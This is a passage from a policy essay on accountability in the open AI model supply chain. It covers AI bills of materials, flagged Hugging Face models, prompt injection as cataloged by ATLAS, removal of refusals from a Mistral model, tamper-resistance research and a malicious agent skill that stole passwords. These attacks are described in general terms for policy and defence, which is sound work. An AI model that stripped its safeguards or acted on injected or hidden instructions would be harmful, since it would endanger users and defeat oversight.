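An AI bill of materials is a list that can include training data, known limitations and safety risks as well as software. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a free tool to generate these lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average list scored 54.3 out of 100 for completeness and the best scored 68.7. All the lists included the model's name and version, and 73% included a licence. Only 39% named any datasets and 10% included a safety-risk assessment. Only 211 models had a meaningful description.

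These scores measure how much the tool could extract from public pages, not how many publishers make such lists themselves. The number who do is probably far smaller. Some fields, such as intended use, were empty for every model, so the tool may have missed information on the page. Less popular models seem to have worse records. Only 7.1% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models of all kinds declared a training dataset in the site's data fields, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*.

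Gaps in the record are also harder to fill for models than for ordinary software. A scanner can often find a program's components by examining its files, even if the supplier didn't list them. Nobody can reconstruct a full list of training data from a model's weights, so users have to rely on what the publisher declares. SLSA and Sigstore don't solve this problem because, as *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out, they largely leave out where the data came from, how a model has changed and how it behaves when it runs.

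### Giving a flawed model a number

No identifier for flawed models seems to be as widely used as CVE numbers are for software. The closest equivalent may be a database kept by the security company Protect AI. It lists models that the company's scanners have flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. By January 2026 it listed 16,977 models.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found the names of 3,757 of these models (22%) in code across 5,040 GitHub repositories. Not all of these references are dangerous, since the most common was to a test model that Hugging Face itself had made, and a scanner's warning doesn't prove that a file is malicious. But the researchers also looked for recurring patterns in code from 817 of the repositories, and none of the patterns included a check of where the model had come from.

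One flagged model, a small text classifier called distilbert-student, had been downloaded more than 655,000 times. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it. Only four of the 24 had switched to a safer file format, and scanners hadn't checked most of them.

A public record for a flawed model could give the file's hash, its known descendants and a test that reveals the problem. It wouldn't need the author's name, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a flaw. A hidden program that steals passwords obviously counts, but a model without refusals would be as hard to classify here as it is for hosting sites.

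Numbers can also identify techniques. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE system, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Prompt injection, slipping instructions into text that a model will read, is numbered AML.T0051. The number stays the same however someone words the instructions, so a company can ask a supplier whether it has tested for AML.T0051.

Publishing an entry could also help attackers. With software, researchers usually tell the developer about a flaw and wait for a fix before publishing the details. Waiting is less useful if the technique works on weights people have already downloaded, and there may be no developer to tell. A catalogue can describe a dangerous technique in general terms, but then defenders may not have enough detail to test for it.

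### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of xz is readable code, so once Freund had found the strange script, he could work out what it did. Tan had put the backdoor itself in the test files, which people couldn't read the same way. According to the project's notes, written long before Tan arrived, many of these files had "no better 'source code' than the files themselves". The same is true of a model's weights, but they make up almost the whole model. A developer could also publish the training data and code, but repeating a large model's training to check them could cost millions of dollars.

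People can still test how a model behaves, and the software's behaviour first alerted Freund to the backdoor. But he was lucky that the backdoor slowed down ordinary logins. A backdoor in a model's weights might give no such sign.

Fixes also reach software users more easily. Debian replaced the bad xz with version 5.4.5, which it labelled "5.6.1+really5.4.5-1" so that computers would treat it as newer than 5.6.1 and could install it as a normal update. This worked because Debian's users all get xz from Debian, under one name. Someone who has downloaded a model often just has a file, which may have been renamed, and nothing on their computer checks for a better version. Some companies went on using vulnerable versions of Log4j long after the fix, but they could at least replace Log4j without changing the rest of the program. To remove a bad parent from a merged model, someone usually has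 to merge the other parents again.

Most of these safeguards could work for agent skills, which authors can sign and update like ordinary software.

Prompting tricks and training recipes are the hardest case because there may be no package to sign, and a signature on a post no longer matches once someone rewords it. A company could list the published methods it used in a bill of materials, but outsiders often couldn't check the list against the finished product.

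## Should responsibility rest on the author at all?

Even if every AI Dungeon player who helped discover step-by-step prompting in 2020 could be identified, it would make little sense to blame them for a cyberattack that used a modern reasoning model. Harm from a technique usually depends on later choices by others, such as the company that trained the model, whoever modified it, the site that hosted it and the firm that deployed it. Researchers and developers have proposed duties for each of them. Some also want governments to watch for new techniques and modified models, whoever made them.

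Two other cases are useful to compare with the prompting discovery. In one, Venice.ai commissioned a version of a Mistral model without the usual refusals. In the other, an attacker changed the Paperclip skills after publication to steal passwords.

### Planning for what others will do to a model

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that rules on original developers will be necessary. These developers are few compared with the people who modify their models, and they usually have the money and expertise to run tests. The rules would require them to consider likely modifications when they assess a model's risks, identify which ones would make it too dangerous, and add safeguards where feasible.

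Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain what this could mean for open-weight models. They want developers to judge a model by the most that a skilled, well-funded outsider could get out of it. A developer would release the weights freely only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone removed the model's refusals. It would release a riskier model in stages or only to approved users, and withhold one that posed an unacceptable risk.

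Z.ai helped write this framework, which cites the company's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Yet Anthropic, a competitor, later found that model's safeguards easy to bypass. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but it doesn't make the safeguards last.

A developer can argue that its model adds little danger because similar models are already available. Tse and colleagues accept this comparison as part of the assessment but warn that small increases can add up over many releases. If ten releases each raised the risk of some attack by 5%, the total increase would be 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

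### How well can developers protect a model?

Most of the available methods are still weak. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews five kinds: choosing training data carefully, training a model to resist later changes, testing it after deliberate modification, releasing it in stages, and tracing the models derived from it.

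The most promising safeguard is probably to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that someone who modifies the model finds less to unlock. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers filtered out text about biological hazards. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models protected only after training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that filtering makes a model durably resistant, because the advantage could disappear in their tests.

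Filtering has other limits. Casper and colleagues point out that a model without dangerous knowledge can still use a textbook someone gives it. Filtering may not suit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. It also does little to preserve a habit such as refusing harmful requests.

Training a model to resist modification has so far done little to slow attackers. When outside researchers tested such methods, the best withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even a model that resisted thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars.

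Developers can test how a model would behave after modification, but they rarely report such tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release.

Closed models can also become more capable than their tests showed when somebody posts a better scaffold or prompt. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company described how it took later enhancements into account. Microsoft, which had promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months to allow for progress in fine-tuning and tools, scored 50%, as did Anthropic. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind scored 25%, NVIDIA scored 10%, and the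 other six scored 0%. These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less in practice.

A newer assessment gives little reason to think the policies have become much stronger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies' safety frameworks from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. The grades cover much more than later enhancements, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores.

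In the prompting case, OpenAI couldn't have tested GPT-3 with a trick that nobody had found, but a duty to re-test would have applied once the trick was public. Mistral could easily foresee that somebody would remove its model's refusals, and a developer in that position can test the model without them before release. Such rules would have helped much less against the Paperclip attack, which depended mainly on what agents had permission to run.

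### Should the modifier answer?

Rules on original developers leave a gap because a modifier can undo safeguards that the law required. Williams and colleagues note that the regulator might then have no power to step in. A developer could also set up a separate company to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the developer to do.

Developers' terms don't fill the gap. Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Only 21.2% referred to a policy on acceptable use, while 61.4% had permissive licences, which allow almost any use. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither their descriptions nor their licences mention it. US courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms that people had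 no real notice of.

Chae and colleagues propose licences written for AI models and a standard safety card that lists a model's parent models. These would help an honest modifier who wants to know what they are working with, but someone using an invented name could ignore both.

Direct legal duties would let a regulator act against the modifier. But modifiers range from hobbyists to multinationals, and Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator could supervise them all. Many couldn't manage heavy paperwork, and some wouldn't know that they had damaged a safeguard. The paper therefore recommends voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, while governments track harm from modified models. If that harm proved serious enough, some modifiers could face binding rules.

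Williams and colleagues suggest a test for deciding which people who modify a model should be regulated. It applies only if the original model is regulated. The rules would cover anyone who knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or who had another reason to think their change might have made the model too dangerous. These people would have to register, describe the change and its purpose, and show that they had kept the risk acceptable. Similarly, a company that modifies a certified aircraft must show that the change is compatible with the original design and that the aircraft is still safe.

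This test suits safeguard removal better than the EU's computing threshold does, because it depends on what somebody changed. It would also affect relatively few people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers of models without safeguards, which is about 0.4% of the 247,838 model authors in an earlier count of Hugging Face.

Venice.ai and the creator of Dolphin would probably have to register if the rule covered a model of that size. The AI Dungeon players wouldn't, since they removed no safeguards and had no reason to expect danger. The Paperclip attacker and many people who publish under throwaway names would presumably ignore the rule.

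Even so, it is worth some effort to hold people responsible for publishing modified models. Tse and colleagues point out that users with few skills don't need to remove safeguards themselves if a capable team has already done it and shared the result. A rule that covered only published models would miss private misuse, but it would apply when one person's work becomes available to everyone else.

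### Responsibility according to control

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues in his essay *Responsibility follows control* (2026, on his site dri.es) that everyone involved should answer for the decisions they controlled. Model developers would answer for testing and release, hosts for recording where files came from and checking that they are intact, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where separate rules apply to car makers, drivers and the bars that serve them alcohol.

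Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* describes a similar division of responsibility, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub. To prevent sexual deepfakes, for example, the original developer can screen the training data, a modifier can add filters, a host can remove models made to produce them, and an app developer can give victims a way to report abuse.

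A company can misuse this principle to shift its own responsibility onto others. After the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last, the company objected that the approach penalised open-source efforts. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that businesses decide how to fine-tune and deploy its open-weight models. That is true, but Mistral chose to give them that control and could foresee some of what they would do with it.

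Buytaert partly avoids this problem because he treats the release as a decision the developer must answer for. But he would let a government block a release only if the model made mass-casualty harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, the month before GLM-5.3 came out, he knew of no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point.

Dividing responsibility also makes it easier for each party to blame the others. Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of modification and redistribution make it harder to work out who is accountable for harm. Vague shared duties would make this worse, so each party needs to know which checks it must carry out. In the Venice case, Mistral could be required to test the model without its refusals, Venice.ai to state what it had changed, and redistributors to keep that statement with every copy.

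### Duties for whoever puts the system to use

A deployer often has the last chance to prevent harm. The controls Buytaert lists include an agent's permissions, the actions that need a person's approval, the logs, and a way to undo mistakes. A deployer does not need to know who wrote the model or the skill to limit what an agent does. EU law already places many duties on companies that sell products containing other people's software.

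This proposal fits the Paperclip attack best. A deployer that stopped its agents from running newly downloaded programs would have blocked the password stealer even if no registry had detected a problem.

Such controls depend on people using them properly. Someone who approves a hundred actions a day may stop reading them, and a hobbyist who runs an agent at home has no security team. The deployer may also want to cause harm. Partnership on AI therefore separates reckless use, which product-safety rules can reduce, from deliberate misuse, which may require public measures such as stronger biosecurity.

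The distinction matters for models like the Venice version. The makers of the openly malicious applications that 10a Labs found would be unlikely to follow a deployer's safety rules, but other developers might, especially if they had chosen the model for convenience. A deployer can't remove the ability that step-by-step prompting gives a model, but it can restrict what the model may do with that ability.

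### Watching techniques instead of people

A public body could also monitor techniques without trying to find their authors. Williams and colleagues want governments to investigate whether harm came from modified models, because they found surprisingly few verified cases. Casper and colleagues want better ways to test thousands of models and trace how they spread. A monitor could also run each promising prompt or scaffold on a fixed set of models and tell developers how much it helps.

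Tests like this could have shown in the summer of 2020 that step-by-step prompting made GPT-3 better at arithmetic. They would have given developers an early reason to repeat their own tests, though they wouldn't have shown which harms might follow years later.

For the Venice version, a monitor could look for copies and report any dangerous ones to the hosts. Downloaded copies would remain, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from hosting sites as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users.

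Monitoring might have helped most in the Paperclip case. Nobody noticed the malicious instructions for three weeks, but the takedown took only hours, so faster detection would have protected far more people than faster removal.

A monitor would miss techniques that people share only in private groups, and publishing its results could draw attention to dangerous techniques. It would also need an agreement with somebody who can act on a warning, because a government that paid for the tests but gave nobody a duty to respond would mostly get a record of what went wrong.

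### Should people have to identify themselves?

Most of these duties would be easier to enforce if people had to prove who they were. Williams and colleagues describe two precedents in EU law. Suppliers of certain chemicals that can be used to make bombs must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose. Food businesses must be able to say who supplied a product and to whom they sold it. Under a similar rule for models, anyone who modified a model would have to identify only the person or company that supplied it to them, and an investigator could follow the chain from there.

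Identification could deter some attackers and help victims. Marta, whom the cleaning app's advice put in hospital, could at least bring a claim against the person who merged the model. A researcher who found a flaw would know whom to warn. Identification would do less against a skilled attacker with a stolen identity, or against someone who, like Weidmann, doesn't mind being known.

Anonymity also protects people who criticise powerful companies. The group that accused Huawei of copying a model might have kept quiet if its members had needed to prove their identities. But when critics are anonymous, the people they accuse may have no remedy.

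An identity rule might also deprive the field of useful discoveries. The two Reddit users who later put their real names on the YaRN paper might have accepted such a rule, but someone with a casual idea and little to gain might not bother. Others might move to sites with looser rules, and Buytaert warns that restrictions in general should not merely shift access to another country or channel. Williams and colleagues add that close monitoring of modifiers could encourage widespread surveillance.

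Whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends partly on how common attackers are. Suppose 1,000 people publish something and ten of them are attackers. An identity check deters half the attackers and 10% of everyone else, so it prevents five attacks and loses 99 honest contributions. The check is worthwhile if an average attack does more than about 20 times as much harm as an average contribution does good. If only one person in 10,000 is an attacker, that threshold rises to about 2,000 times. These numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests stricter checks for skills that can run code on other people's computers than for posts about how to word a question.

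Sites could also ask for less than a public legal name. A site could keep the name private unless a court ordered its release. This would help victims, though a company with good lawyers might also get a court order to expose a critic. A lasting pseudonym with a working contact address would be enough to warn the author about a flaw, but not to claim damages.

An identity check would probably have deterred some of the AI Dungeon players without preventing any harm. It would have made little difference to Venice.ai, which is a known company. The Paperclip attacker would have faced an extra obstacle, and investigators might have had somewhere to start.

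### Who could have acted?

The table compares the three cases.

| | Prompting discovery | Venice version | Paperclip attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could foresee the harm? | Hardly anyone in 2020, but later the companies that trained models to use the method | Venice.ai, Dolphin's creator and Mistral, at least in general terms | The attacker in detail, registries and deployers in general terms |
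| Who could prevent or reduce it? | Companies, by testing their models before release | Mistral when it released the weights, Venice.ai and Dolphin's creator when they removed the refusals, and hosts in part | The attacker, the registry by checking new versions, and deployers by limiting what agents could run |
| Whom can others still reach? | Those companies and a few named early posters | Mistral, Venice.ai, Dolphin's creator and the main hosts, but not everyone who has a copy | The registry, GitHub and known deployers, but probably not the attacker |

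Authors deserve very different amounts of responsibility in these cases. The AI Dungeon players did nothing wrong. Venice.ai and Dolphin's creator knew they were removing refusals, so it is fair to expect them to explain that choice and warn users, even though many uses of the model are harmless. The Paperclip attacker deserves most of the blame for the stolen passwords, but a duty that applied only to the attacker would not have protected anyone.

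Making a registry or a deployer do extra work because of somebody else's crime is easier to defend as fair if the work covers only what they control. A registry could be required to check each new version of a popular skill without guaranteeing that it will catch every attack. A deployer could be required to limit what its agents may run, but it shouldn't have to find out who is behind an account called karli-paperclip.
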